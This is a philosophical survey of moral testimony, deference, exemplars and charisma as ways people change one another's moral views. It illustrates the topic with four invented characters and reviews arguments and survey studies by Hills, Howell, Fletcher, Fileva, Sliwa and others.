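# Moral Testimony, Exemplars and Charisma as Sources of Value Change

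## Four ways one person can change another's moral views

Moral testimony, exemplars and charisma are three means by which one person can change another's moral views. Moral testimony is a statement that something is right, wrong, good or bad, offered to a listener as a reason to believe it. An exemplar is a person whom others admire as a model of how to live or act. Charisma is a personal power to win followers that does not depend on office, argument or proven competence. Moral philosophers have written mostly about testimony and exemplars, while most work on charisma comes from sociologists and leadership researchers. Much of the discussion in each field is about whether people's values improve when another person changes them.

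One example can illustrate all four ways. Arjun, Tess, Edith and Carl eat meat, and a year later all four believe that eating meat is wrong.

Over lunch, a colleague argued to Arjun that it is wrong to make an animal suffer badly for a pleasure one could get some other way, that meat production does this, and that eating meat is therefore wrong. Arjun looked for a flaw in the argument, found none, changed his mind and accepted the conclusion.

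Tess had begun to feel uneasy about meat and asked a sensible friend she had trusted for years. The friend told her that eating meat is wrong, and Tess believed her without asking why.

Edith rents a room from a retired nurse who has not eaten meat for thirty years and never lectures anyone about it. The nurse is the kindest and steadiest person Edith knows. Edith began to want to live like her, and along the way she came to think that eating meat is wrong.

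Carl went to a public meeting because someone had a spare ticket. The speaker described a single calf, moved the audience to silence and then to its feet, and told them that they were the generation that would end this. Carl left a convinced vegetarian. The next morning he could remember the calf but few reasons for his new view.

The initials stand for argument, testimony, exemplar and charisma. Eating meat is the standard example in this literature, and *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) opens with it. Tess closely resembles Eleanor, a character from an earlier article by Hills who reappears in *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) and *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity* (Brick 2024).

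### Argument, testimony and deference

An argument gives the listener reasons he can assess without considering who offered them. If Arjun had found the same three sentences on an unsigned leaflet, the argument would have been just as good or bad. The friend's remark to Tess that "eating meat is wrong" carries weight because the friend said it, and the same words on an unsigned leaflet would have given her almost no reason to believe them.

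Testimony is something a speaker does, and the listener may not accept it. Tess could have listened to her friend and remained unconvinced, but she deferred. Moral deference means adopting a moral view because another person holds it, without relying on one's own grasp of the reasons. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, adds that deference depends on what sustains a belief as well as what started it. Suppose that a month later Tess reads about pig farming, sees for herself why her friend said what she did, and would now hold the view even if her friend dropped it. Tess has then stopped deferring, because her friend's word prompted the belief but no longer sustains it.

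Howell's definition also covers deference without a speaker. One could in principle learn what somebody believes from a brain scan and adopt the belief on that ground. One could even defer to one's past self. Howell imagines someone with "moral amnesia" who has lost his old values, discovers that he used to think abortion wrong, and takes up the belief again simply because it was once his. Deferring in action is different from deferring in belief. A man who wears the shirt his wife picks out may have no opinion about whether it suits him. If Tess had only skipped the sausages at her friend's table, leaving the moral question open, she would have deferred in action but not in belief. Only deference in belief changes a person's values directly.

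Most moral questions involve factual ones, so philosophers single out pure moral deference, which is deference on a moral question by a listener who already has all the relevant non-moral facts. If Tess had no idea how farmers keep and kill animals, she may have adopted her friend's view largely because she assumed her friend knew something about those farms. The case would be pure if Tess had read every report her friend had read, knew what science could tell her about pain in pigs and cattle, and was still undecided, so that her friend could add only a moral verdict. Fletcher (2016), in *Moral Testimony*, borrows a pure case from the philosopher Sarah McGrath. A man has all the information about the death penalty that another person has, has no special reason to distrust his own judgment, and thinks the practice permissible or cannot make up his mind. He then concludes that it is impermissible,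 solely because the other person says so.

Hills and Fletcher use the word "pure" differently. Hills applies it to testimony that comes without reasons, and Fletcher to testimony whose content is a moral claim with no ground given. Neither definition requires that the listener already know the facts, so a bare verdict can still give her factual information. In Fletcher's example, two people agree that eating fish is wrong if fish feel pain when someone catches or kills them, and one of the two is an expert on which creatures feel pain. When the expert says only "eating fish is wrong", the other can infer that fish feel pain, and from that conclude for herself that she should not eat them.

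Even pure deference varies in depth. Howell describes a churchgoer who asks his priest whether to lie when his parents ask if they were good parents. He already believes that he should not lie and that he should honour his father and mother, and he wants someone experienced to tell him which consideration wins. Howell calls this derivative deference, because the priest only works out what the churchgoer's own values imply. Deference is foundational when the priest's word gives the churchgoer a new value that does not follow from any he already had. Tess's deference could be either kind. If she has always thought that animal suffering matters and only wonders how it weighs against habit and family dinners, her deference is derivative. If it had never occurred to her that what happens to a pig could matter, her deference is foundational, and her friend has changed her much more.

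Advice, in the plain sense, is help with deciding what to do, but philosophers disagree about how it relates to testimony. Jones (1999), in *Reply to Wiland*, contrasts "these men are sexist", which is testimony, with "You should join the political movement", which is advice. Hills would instead distinguish them by what the listener does. A person who takes advice scrutinizes it and uses it to guide her own thinking, whereas a person who trusts testimony just believes it. Sliwa rejects this distinction and treats moral advice as the kind of moral testimony that answers practical questions, as when a couple asks a friend whether it would be fair to let the richer set of parents pay more towards the wedding. *Thinking Together* (Habgood-Coote 2024) develops a third view, on which advising is less like making a statement than like thinking a problem through with someone. The rest of this report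 does not depend on which view is right. Advice in the plain sense may or may not lead to deference, depending on whether the listener ends up relying on the reasons or on the adviser. Philosophers called pessimists think something is wrong with moral deference that is not wrong with ordinary deference about, say, train times, and their opponents are called optimists.

### Exemplars and charisma

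Edith's landlady made no claim about meat, so Edith had no testimony to accept. Admiration moved her instead. In *Exemplarist Virtue Theory*, Zagzebski (2010) uses "exemplar" for a paradigmatically good person, whom others identify by admiring her rather than by checking her against a description. Zagzebski holds that admiration brings with it an impulse to imitate. So Edith can want to be more like the nurse without being able to say what is good about her.

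Imitation can be shallow or deep. If Edith merely stops buying bacon, she has copied a behaviour. Emulation is trying to acquire the admired person's motives and traits, not just their behaviour. If Edith emulates the nurse, she tries to notice suffering and care about it as the nurse does, and she changes her diet as a result. That concern can also guide her in new situations where a copied diet would not help, such as deciding whether to buy leather shoes or what to do about the neighbour's neglected dog.

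Carl's speaker has charisma. The German sociologist Max Weber took the term from writing on religion and ascribed to charismatic leaders "specifically exceptional powers or qualities". In *Charisma*, Antonakis, Bastardoz and colleagues (2016) find this too vague to study and instead define charisma as a way of signalling, in which a leader appeals to values, speaks in symbols and images, and shows emotion. On their definition a person can be charismatic and influence nobody, because influence is a result of the signal. Carl's case better fits the broader, everyday idea of charisma as a personal power to win followers, but their definition does describe what the speaker did. The speaker used the calf as a symbol, appealed to values by talking of a generation that would end this, and showed obvious emotion.

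One way to tell the four routes apart is to ask what would lead each person to eat meat again. Arjun would go back if someone, no matter who, showed him that a premise was false. Tess would go back if she learned that her friend had been repeating something she half remembered, or had since changed her mind. Edith would become less sure of her view if she learned that the nurse had been cruel to her own children, although this has no bearing on how pigs should be treated. Carl may go back after only a few weeks away from the hall.

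### How real cases mix them

Hardly anyone changes their mind in only one of these ways. Carl's speaker may have given a decent argument during the speech, and Carl may have followed it. Antonakis and colleagues note that Aristotle thought leaders should persuade by showing character, stirring emotion and reasoning well, all in the same speech. Tess's friend may also be her exemplar, and Tess may trust her word on meat because she has seen her behave well for years. Even Arjun, who could weigh the claim that it is wrong to cause suffering for a replaceable pleasure, took his colleague's word for what meat production does to animals. And if in a year he has forgotten the argument and remembers only that his clever colleague had a good one, his belief will have come to rest on deference without his noticing.

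It is sometimes hard to tell which route a person took, even when we know the whole story. Fletcher discusses a case from the philosopher Philip Nickel in which a man's friend, who is addicted to heroin and alcohol, asks him for rent money. The loan might let the friend avoid a crisis that would force him to face the addiction. The man asks his mother, who says he should promise to lend the money once the friend gets his life together. If he follows her advice, he may be deferring to her on a moral question. Or he may already share her values and be using her verdict as evidence of how addicts behave, a factual matter she might know more about. He might not be able to tell which he is doing.

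### Truth, justification and ownership

Three questions about a change like Tess's are easy to confuse: whether her new view is true, whether she is justified in holding it, and whether the change was her own.

All four listeners have arrived at the same view, so they are either all right or all wrong. If eating meat is wrong, Carl is as right as Arjun. A reader who doubts that moral views can be true or false can ask instead whether the new view is better than the old one, and the answer will again be the same for all four.

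The four may differ in how well justified their new views are. Sliwa points out that plenty of sensible, generally reliable people think eating meat is fine, and that if Eleanor had happened to ask one of them, she would have come away believing the opposite. Her friend may still have been right, so a true view can rest on poor support. Conversely, if the figures Arjun's colleague relied on turned out to be wrong, through no fault of either of them, Arjun would have had good grounds for a false conclusion. Edith's justification depends on whether admiration is a good guide to who is worth following, and Zagzebski grants that there is no guarantee, even after reflection. Carl's depends on whether a gift for moving a crowd is any evidence of being right, and Antonakis and colleagues expressly do not assume that a charismatic signal is accurate about the leader's competence or the rightness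 of the cause.

Ownership, the hardest of the three to define, is a matter of whether the change came from the listener or merely happened to them. Brick wrote two versions of Eleanor's story that isolate it fairly well. In both, a friend she knows to be reliable tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she becomes a vegetarian. In one version she thinks the matter through for herself before agreeing, and in the other she takes the friend's word. Brick then asked readers whether Eleanor was "being true to herself".

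Whether a view is a person's own is a separate question from whether it is justified. If the friend is a much better judge than Eleanor, taking her word might be better justified and still leave Eleanor with a view that is less her own. A man who works out alone that his neighbours deserve his contempt has a view that is thoroughly his, but it has nothing else in its favour.

This is difficult partly because a view can be someone's own in at least two ways. They may have reached it by their own thinking, or it may fit what they already cared about. Tess did no thinking of her own, but if her deference was derivative, the view she accepted still came from her values. Carl did not do much thinking either. But suppose slaughterhouses had sickened him since he was a boy, he had always laughed the feeling off, and the speaker gave him the courage to take it seriously. It would be odd to say that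 this change was imposed on him.

This bears on any idealised collective process, meaning a procedure that starts from what a group of people value now and works out what they would value if they knew more and had thought for longer together. One example is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal about what a superintelligent AI should act on. People who grow wiser together, even hypothetically, will also influence one another, so whoever specifies the process has to decide whether to allow what happened to Tess, Edith and Carl.

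## What may be lost when a moral view is taken on trust

Suppose Tess's friend had also told her when the last train left. Hardly anyone would mind Tess believing that without checking, yet many people feel that she accepted the remark about meat too easily. Fletcher draws the same contrast within a single conversation. You are on holiday with tickets for a boxing match, and you run into a friend who tells you that the stadium is on 21st Street, so you head there. She then adds that it is morally wrong to watch boxing, and you go back to your hotel instead. You consider her reliable on both points, but only going back to the hotel seems strange.

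Pessimists take this reaction seriously and try to explain it. Howell does so by imagining Google Morals, an app that answers moral questions as readily as a map app gives directions. He thinks something would be amiss with people who simply deferred to it, even if they knew it was reliable. He accepts that young children must defer to become moral agents at all, and that an adult who could reach a moral truth alone only with great difficulty should perhaps almost always defer, because otherwise she is likely to do something wrong. He holds only that it would have been better still to reach the same belief without deferring, and that this is not so for directions.

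### What people outside philosophy think

Philosophers had mostly relied on their own reactions to such cases until Andow (2019), in *Why don't we trust moral testimony?*, surveyed 301 people on MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. He randomly assigned each participant questions about one kind of claim: that a painting is large, that a painting is beautiful, or that an action is immoral. Participants imagined learning this from a friend and, separately, from firsthand experience. For each source, they rated from −100 to 100 how legitimate it would be to rely solely on it, and whether they would know the claim was true if they did.

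| Mean rating | Painting is large | Action is immoral | Painting is beautiful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate to rely on firsthand experience | 47 | 31 | 56 |
| Legitimate to rely on a friend | −1 | −32 | −48 |
| Would know from firsthand experience | 46 | 37 | 53 |
| Would know from a friend | 47 | −22 | −38 |

In the knowledge ratings, participants scored a friend's word about size as highly as looking for themselves, but scored a friend's word about morality 59 points lower than firsthand experience. The contrast between morality and size is less clear in the legitimacy ratings, where participants were wary of relying on a friend about anything, even the size of a painting. Legitimacy ratings dropped from firsthand experience to a friend's word by 63 points for morality and 48 for size, and the difference between those drops could have arisen by chance.

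Andow also asked how often people disagree about such matters, how often they lie or pretend to be good judges, and whether there is a fact of the matter when two people disagree. Participants who got the moral questions reported more disagreement and deception than those who got the questions about size. In his statistical analysis, perceived disagreement accounted for 36% of the gap in legitimacy ratings and perceived deception for 35%, but these shares overlap, so they cannot be added together. Neither accounted for the gap in knowledge ratings, and beliefs about whether there is a fact of the matter did not explain either gap. Andow takes this as a sign that at least some of the distrust comes from how much people think others disagree and lie about morality, rather than from a difference in principle between moral and other claims.

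That may be right, but the support for it is thin. Andow measured what people thought about disagreement but did not vary it, so he cannot show that it caused their distrust. His participants also had to imagine a friend condemning an action they knew nothing else about, while someone who defers purely already has all the facts and lacks only a verdict. Howell, writing before the study, argued against explanations of this kind. If disagreement were the only problem, it should seem harmless to defer about whether torturing people for fun is wrong, since almost nobody thinks it acceptable. Yet a person who believed it was wrong only because an app had told her so would seem worse off than a person who deferred on a controversial question.

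### Whether there is any moral knowledge to pass on

A pessimist could be making either of two complaints, and Fletcher adopts the philosopher Robert Hopkins's names for them. Unavailability pessimists think that moral testimony cannot supply moral knowledge. On their view, Tess does not know that eating meat is wrong, even if it is and her friend knows it. Unusability pessimists think that testimony can supply the knowledge but that some norm forbids relying on it. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, offers a parallel from academic life. A journal asks a qualified scholar to review a manuscript, and she learns that the second reviewer is a better judge of it than she is. She would probably reach the right verdict by copying his, but the journal asked for her own judgment.

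Andow's participants sound like unavailability pessimists, since they denied that a friend's word would give them moral knowledge, although he grants that they may not have distinguished knowing that something is wrong from understanding why. Most philosophical pessimists prefer unusability. Fileva explains why they do. Nobody needs certified moral experts in order to learn from testimony, only people whom one can justifiably regard as more reliable than oneself, and most of us know someone wiser than we are on some moral subject. (Recognising such a person is the credentials problem, a difficulty of its own.)

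But if some people know more about morality than others, it is hard to say why deferring to them should seem odd. Sarah McGrath turned this into a puzzle for moral realists, who think there are moral facts. Realists hold that these facts are neither trivial nor beyond everyone's reach, so some people should know more about them than others. We would then expect people to defer about right and wrong as casually as they defer about train times, but they do not. McGrath thinks this casts at least some initial doubt on moral realism.

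Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgements are more like desires than beliefs and cannot be true or false. Hopkins spelled out how this could dissolve the puzzle. If there is no moral knowledge, the friend has none to pass on. Fletcher objects that few non-cognitivists today would want this answer, because most now hold that people can have moral knowledge, in a sense of "knowledge" that suits their theory. Andow's results do not support this answer either. His participants agreed more strongly that there was a fact of the matter about morality than about size, but distrusted moral testimony anyway. This is weak evidence, as he says, because his moral example was hitting people just because you feel like it and his example about size was whether the Empire State Building is large. Howell reports that moral deference still seems wrong to him when he assumes that moral judgements are objectively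 true and that experts exist. A non-cognitivist could reply that someone who assumes morality is objective for the sake of argument keeps the habits of a person for whom it is not. Still, anyone who believes in moral facts has to explain what Tess lacks, if it is not knowledge.

### Understanding why

The loss most often proposed is moral understanding. Philip Nickel argued that morality requires people to understand moral claims as well as believe the correct ones, and Hills built the best-known version of the argument around Eleanor, on whom Tess is modelled. For Hills, understanding why something is wrong is a set of abilities. Someone with this understanding can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can also draw the moral conclusion from the reason, name the reason when given the conclusion, and do both in similar cases.

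Arjun and Tess differ on most of this list. Suppose someone offers each of them a plate of mussels. Arjun thinks meat is wrong because producing it causes suffering, so he can ask whether mussels suffer. Tess has only her friend's word that meat is wrong, so she has to guess whether a mussel counts as meat or go back and ask her friend.

Hills thinks good character depends on moral understanding, and so does moral worth, the credit people earn for doing the right thing for the right reasons. She concludes that we have strong reasons not to defer to moral experts, though she allows exceptions. She notes wide agreement that children may trust moral testimony, and that some adults perhaps should too if they have good grounds to think their own judgement biased.

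Howell doubts the step about right reasons. Two children learn from their priest that lying is wrong. Bobby tells the truth because the priest said so, and Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong. She knows this from the priest, but his word is not her reason for being honest. If testimony can give knowledge, Tess may refuse the sausages because eating meat is wrong, just as Arjun does. A defender of Hills could answer that Tess has only the thin reason "because it is wrong" and lacks the fuller one, "because the pig suffered".

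A second reply is that the friend could have explained her reasons. Some philosophers argue on these grounds that testimony can pass on understanding. Fileva answers, in line with Howell's definition, that once Tess grasped the reasons she would have stopped deferring. That seems correct, and it makes the problem with deference look easier to fix, because Tess might only have needed to ask her friend one more question over lunch.

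Howell also invents two characters to argue that the defect in deference can be separate from a lack of understanding. Urkel knows every moral theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions, so he asks Google whether causing unnecessary pain is bad and then reasons flawlessly from the answer. He would pass nearly all of Hills's tests for understanding, yet something is still badly wrong with him. Ursula cannot explain her actions and takes other people's word for the theory behind them, but she reliably does the right thing and feels as she should about it. Howell finds her admirable. If he is right about both, a lack of understanding cannot be all that people object to in deference.

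Fileva's objection is simpler and, I suspect, harder to meet. People rely on moral intuitions all the time without understanding them. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone turns it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man into its path. Many people judge the two cases differently, and philosophers have struggled for decades to say what justifies this. Yet hardly anyone tells these people to suspend judgement until they can explain themselves. If relying on a hunch without understanding is acceptable but relying on a friend's word without understanding is not, the lack of understanding cannot explain the difference. The objection does not challenge the idea that understanding is worth having, since without it Tess still does not know what to do about the mussels.

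### Feeling

Fletcher thinks that focusing on understanding obscures how strange the psychology of moral deference is. "The stadium is on 21st Street, Ruth told me" sounds ordinary, but listeners may take "It's wrong to watch boxing, Ruth told me" for a joke.

Fletcher's explanation starts from feelings such as anger, guilt and resentment, which he thinks are at least very hard to form on someone's word alone. Such a feeling responds to something a person seems to see in its target, as when she resents a colleague for not doing his share. A listener who is told only "my cousin did something immoral" may believe it but has nothing to be angry about. People also experience these feelings as deserved and have little direct control over them. Someone who has considered the death penalty carefully and finds it acceptable will not start to resent executioners because a person he trusts calls it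 wrong. Fletcher compares him to a diner who may accept an expert critic's opinion that a dish is delicious but still finds it disgusting.

How much this matters depends on what a moral judgement is. If non-cognitivists are right and the judgement consists of such feelings, a person who defers has hardly made one. On hybrid theories, which take a moral judgement to be a belief combined with a feeling, she has only the belief. Realists can use the idea too, if they think moral beliefs are about which feelings are fitting. The deferrer then believes that resentment is the right response but does not feel it. This gives at least some realists an answer to McGrath, because they can accept that testimony can pass on true moral beliefs and still explain why the result seems odd.

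Fletcher's account predicts that people will find it just as odd to defer about what is beautiful, lovable or disgusting as about what is moral. They should not find it odd to defer about what a foreign word means or who can play chess, since no particular feeling goes with those judgements. Andow's participants rated a friend's word even lower on beauty than on morality, as Fletcher would expect.

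Fileva objects that people often make moral judgments without feeling, and that nobody minds. A person may think a famine in a distant country is terrible and not be upset by it. Another may accept an argument that he should give away much of his income without feeling that he should. Fletcher concedes that someone who has argued himself into vegetarianism may be unable to blame people who eat meat, so Arjun could feel as little about his new view as Tess does about hers. Carl left the meeting with plenty of feeling but few reasons. If a lack of feeling were the only problem with deference, his change of mind would be less flawed than Tess's.

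### Character

On Howell's own account, which covers both understanding and feeling, a virtue such as generosity is a lasting disposition in which beliefs, feelings and motives support one another. A belief that someone holds by deference tends to be isolated. It lacks the feelings and motives that usually go with such a belief, and it does not come from any virtue the person already has, beyond a wish to get moral questions right.

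Howell argues that the need to defer can reveal an existing fault. Having to ask the way to Boston reveals no such fault, but someone who has to ask whether suffering is bad must lack feelings that most people have. Deference can also leave a person with a true moral belief but without the feelings that normally accompany it. Howell compares this to someone indifferent to opera who accepts from a knowledgeable friend that Verdi's *Aida* is a great work. The belief may be right, but she may still have no wish to hear the opera. Similarly, a person who learns from someone else that he ought to give to the needy may feel no inclination to give, or may give and feel only a selfish pang. A psychopath could learn every moral truth from Google Morals, an imagined service that answers moral questions correctly, and care about none of them.

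People improve their moral views by letting principles and reactions to particular cases correct each other, and a belief is hard to fit into that process when the person holding it doesn't know the reasons for it. If Tess accepts on trust that eating meat is wrong, she may not notice that the reasons could also count against the leather sofa she is about to buy. Howell adds that someone with many such beliefs will praise and blame in ways that look random to other people, who will find it hard to trust her.

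According to Fileva, Roger Crisp argues that anyone who believes a fully virtuous person grasps both moral principles and how to apply them is already committed to pessimism about moral testimony. She replies that a method can fall short of what a perfectly wise person would do without being inappropriate. Judging by gut feeling also falls short, but people accept it.

This reply is a stronger objection to Crisp than to Howell, who claims only that deference leaves a person worse off than she might be. But Howell's claims are mostly about what deference fails to guarantee. Over a year of cooking and reading, Tess may develop feelings and reasons that support her belief, and by Howell's own definition she will then have stopped deferring. His account gives good reason to worry about views that people accept and never think about again, but much less reason to object to accepting a friend's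 word as a start.

### Whose view it is

Deference can also seem objectionable because the deferrer gives up her autonomy, or self-government, a suggestion Fileva credits to Julia Driver. To test it, Fileva separates governing one's actions from governing one's beliefs. A private who obeys an order he thinks immoral has compromised his control over what he does, but he still judges for himself. Tess, by contrast, was not ordered to give up meat, but she let someone else settle what she thinks about eating it.

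Howell asks which of Tess's acts is supposed to be unfree. She chose to ask her friend, chose to believe her, and can now choose whether to act on the belief. All thinking depends on outside influences, and if that destroyed autonomy, nobody would have any. Other philosophers say Tess has indirect autonomy, because she decides whose answer to accept even though she does not work it out herself. A pessimist could insist that morality requires direct autonomy, but would then have to say why medicine does not, and why people may trust intuitions they cannot explain, which they did not reason their way to either.

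In a related proposal, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen traces the discomfort to the ideal of authenticity, or being true to oneself. Brick tested this with her two versions of Eleanor's story. In a first study, 451 participants rated how true Eleanor was to herself, giving her an average of 3.82 out of 5 when she thought for herself and 2.50 when she deferred. They also felt more warmly towards the Eleanor who thought for herself, by 3.60 to 2.86. The authenticity ratings statistically accounted for about three-quarters of that difference in warmth.

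A second study, with about 900 people and a seven-point scale, added a question about cooking. Eleanor hears from her friend that meat cooks best in a searing pan and either believes it or looks into it. Participants liked her equally in both cases (4.94). They thought her a little less true to herself when she took the cooking tip on trust, but her score for this stayed above the midpoint, whereas it fell below when she deferred about whether to eat meat at all.

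These results support Mogensen's explanation of the reaction, but they also show that the reaction is mild. The Eleanor who deferred on the moral question got 2.86 on a scale where 3 was neutral, and 4.11 in the second study, where 4 was neutral. People mostly failed to admire her rather than disapproving of her. Participants were also more willing to call Eleanor true to herself if they agreed that eating meat is wrong. So when people say that someone's change of heart was genuinely her own, they may partly mean that they approve of the view she reached.

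Authenticity may not deserve this weight. Mogensen thinks the ideal does not survive serious scrutiny. If he is right, the reaction rests on a mistake, and his explanation helps the optimists. Brick suggests that much depends on what people have in mind. They may think that a person's moral outlook is the core of who she is, or they may suspect the deferrer of posing, that is, of caring more about her friend's good opinion than about animals. Posing is a fault, but someone can defer without posing. Fileva objects that moral considerations easily override authenticity, so authenticity cannot explain why people would not defer systematically if that gave them the best chance of being right.

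### Losing the knack

Every example so far has involved a single act of deference, which might do much less harm than a lifetime of deference. Howell describes Gary, who wants to do right but does not trust his intuitions and has no patience for moral theory. He asks Google Morals every moral question and follows its answers.

Howell questions whether Gary, who takes his moral views on trust, is neglecting his job like a surgeon who arrives in the operating theatre relying on a textbook. The surgeon signed up for his job, and Gary never did. If working out right and wrong is his job, Gary can say that he quits, and that the least he can do is make sure he acts correctly.

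The comparison with skill still holds, because people become good at tennis and stay good by playing, not just by hearing which shot to play. Howell thinks that deference can undermine virtues or hold back their development, since people who have only been told what is right are poorly prepared to feel and act reliably when nobody is there to tell them. Gary, who relies on an app for moral answers, would not know what to do if it stopped working, and he would struggle to notice if it began to give bad answers.

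This lets a pessimist object to deference even when nothing is wrong with any single case of it, but how strong the objection is depends on how often a person defers and what she does afterwards. Children start by taking nearly everything from their elders, and most of them learn to judge for themselves. An adult who defers on one difficult question and then argues about the answer for a week may get more practice than if she had decided alone in ten minutes. Gary loses the skill because he only obeys the answers he is given.

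### When a whole group defers

Fileva thinks that the accounts based on understanding, feeling, virtue and autonomy all fail for the same reason. Each looks for a fault in an individual believer or her belief, and each would equally condemn people who rely on their own hunches or their own dispassionate reasoning, though nobody objects to them. She says that people object to relying on someone else's understanding or feeling in place of one's own, and that explaining this objection requires looking at the community.

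She defends a moderate pessimism, which holds that there is a presumption against deference on moral questions but not on most other subjects. Moral deference is "guilty until proven innocent", though good reasons can defeat the presumption, for instance when the stakes are high and someone else is more likely to be right. The philosophers Daniel Groll and Jason Decker deny that morality is special here. They think deference looks bad only when it exposes ignorance of something everyone should know, and that a person who needed a friend to tell her that 2 + 2 = 4 would look just as bad. Fileva answers that people also dislike deference on hard moral questions. She adds that people accept it when someone who could work out a restaurant tip leaves it to a friend out of laziness, but they expect the same person to at least try to answer a moral question before deferring.

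Fileva's explanation is that Western societies treat finding out what is right as a shared task, much like governing a democracy. She calls this collective moral governance. These societies assume that every adult without a serious impairment can make moral judgements, and they expect each to do so as both a duty and a right. Everyone's arguments count, and so do everyone's intuitions, because a conclusion that many people find hard to accept may be flawed. To keep people in practice, these societies discourage statements like "I believe the war is just because Beth told me that it is." Physics is different because nobody thinks a vote of the whole population would improve it. Collective moral governance also explains the appeal of the accounts Fileva rejects, since people can do their part only if they use both their understanding and their feelings.

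In Shakespeare's *Henry V*, the king walks among his soldiers in disguise and says that his cause is just. A soldier called Williams replies, "That's more than we know", and his comrade Bates adds that if the cause is wrong, their obedience clears them of the crime. Neither man defers to the king about whether the war is just, because neither forms a view on it. Fileva thinks they still fail to do their part, because they should reach a judgement and object if they find the war unjust.

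Not every society expects people to work out moral questions for themselves. Some religious communities look to a holy book or a spiritual leader, some traditional ones look to their elders, and Plato thought that everyone should listen to philosophers. The political philosopher John Kekes defends moral authorities, arguing that people can flourish while relying on them. One of Fileva's worries about a society that relies on moral authorities concerns dignity. Some people will grow up under pressure to defer even where they think they see the truth better than the authority does, and others may choose deference and regret it. She cites Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, who devoted his life to serving a lord whose path proved misguided. Stevens reflects that he can't even say "I made my own mistakes".

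Her other worry, which she thinks more important, is about getting things right. The authority may turn out to be selfish, and even a very wise one cannot consider every perspective that a complicated question calls for. When people defer, their agreement also adds little evidence. If a thousand people think about a war separately and nine hundred come to oppose it, that is some reason to oppose it. If the nine hundred took their view from one preacher, their number adds almost nothing to the preacher's own opinion, and far fewer people are left to notice anything he has overlooked. Each of them may be more likely to be right for having listened to him, but the group as a whole is easier to mislead.

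Fileva answers McGrath that people can believe in moral facts and still discourage deference, because they think a community in which everybody looks for those facts is more likely to find them than one in which most people follow others. On this view, the oddness of moral deference is a sign that people are searching for moral truth together, so it gives no reason to doubt that such truth exists.

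Two cases raise problems for Fileva's account. One is Howell's man with moral amnesia. If he first reached his old view by his own judgement, the community has already benefited from that judgement, yet Howell finds this deference problematic too. The other is a woman who thinks a question through, tells everyone what she concluded and why, and then adopts the opinion of someone she considers wiser. She has contributed everything that collective governance requires of her, but she has still deferred. Fileva could reply that few people would keep thinking hard about conclusions they did not intend to hold. That is a guess about motivation, and it would not apply to a group that collected everyone's own judgement before anyone heard whom the others admired.

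## When deferring is justified, and how to tell whom to trust

Few pessimists say people should never defer. Howell and Hills both describe cases in which deferring may be best, but Hills thinks it is far from clear how often such cases occur, as Fritz notes in *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*. Optimists think such cases are very common.

### People who notice more

In *Second-Hand Moral Knowledge* (1999), Jones centres her defence of moral testimony on a man called Peter. He has lived for two years in a cooperative house whose members must all agree before anyone new moves in. His housemates have several times turned down men they found sexist. Peter is committed to opposing sexism but is bad at spotting it. Sometimes the others can get him to see what they mean, but often he can't grasp their reasons. He feels it would be irresponsible simply to trust their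 judgement, so he moves out. Jones thinks that he should have believed the women he lived with, and that he would then have gained moral knowledge from them.

Wiland (1999), who reviewed the paper, doubts that Peter would be taking any moral claim on trust. Suppose Peter already believes that treating women differently from men is unjust unless some special reason excuses it. Once his housemates tell him that a candidate treats women differently, he can conclude for himself that the candidate is probably sexist, having trusted them only about the candidate's behaviour. This may describe some people in Peter's position, but it does not fit Peter very well. Someone who lacked only that fact would see the problem on hearing it, whereas Peter often hears the reasons and still cannot see why anyone would call a candidate sexist.

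Wiland's other point, that believing the women would not have told Peter whether to stay, is harder to dismiss. Peter could accept that they were right about every candidate and still prefer a house that decides by majority vote. Jones and Schroeter (2014) later defended a bolder claim than the one about Peter, arguing that people can learn moral reasons as well as verdicts from others, and can then act for those reasons. They think philosophers have underestimated this by overlooking how often members of a moral community deliberate and decide together.

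Sliwa argues that Peter's situation is ordinary. In two of her examples, Anna, a journalist about to travel to a dangerous area, asks a friend whether evading her family's questions about the trip would amount to lying, and Susan asks a friend whether the pranks her own friends have been playing on a new girl in class have turned into bullying. Both may know all the relevant facts. Anna can be quite sure that her family will accuse her of lying if they find out, and still not know whether the accusation would be fair.

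Sliwa suggests that an adviser might see this better because she is less biased or more skilled. Susan is likely to make excuses for her friends, and if she tries to correct for that, she may overdo it and treat harmless jokes as cruelty. Sliwa compares the skill of applying a moral concept to reading an X-ray, where a doctor has to see many images before she can tell a sign of disease from a harmless blotch. Someone who grew up with many siblings may have had more practice at noticing unfairness than an only child, and a student from a minority group may be quicker than her white classmates to tell a racist joke from a merely tasteless one. Sliwa adds that background doesn't guarantee good judgment, since a woman may see sexism where there is none. She also thinks that relying on a good judge can train the listener, as a junior doctor learns by asking a senior one about difficult images.

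Hills would prefer Susan to treat the friend's answer as material for her own thinking. Sliwa replies that this may be what Susan should avoid. If she distrusts her judgement because the culprits are her friends, the same bias could affect any further reflection, and she may talk herself out of advice she has good reason to take. Sliwa adds that people should not believe everything a reliable person tells them. If your doctor recommends a spoonful of cyanide for a headache, you should weigh his advice against what else you know about cyanide.

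The examples that make deference look bad are much stranger than Anna's or Susan's. Sliwa describes Sam, who sees a child drowning, worries about his expensive suit, and phones a friend to ask whether he should jump in. Something is badly wrong with Sam, but Sliwa thinks the fault is that he doesn't already know the answer. Since he doesn't, calling is the best thing he can do. Like a severely colour-blind person asking about colours, he doesn't need to be good at choosing advisers, because almost anyone can judge better than he can. Sliwa also describes Maria, who has no confidence in herself and leaves every moral decision to her husband. That is disturbing, but it would be just as disturbing if she let him decide what she wears and eats.

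Groll and Decker reach a similar verdict about cases like Sam's, and they trace the bad impression to ignorance of things everyone should know. They and McGrath also respond to the suggestion that moral truths differ from other truths because anyone can work them out. They point out that, in some sense, anyone can work out a very long sum too, and nobody minds when people trust someone else's answer. McShane (2019) adds, in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, that every major theory of how testimony justifies a belief applies equally well to moral and non-moral claims.

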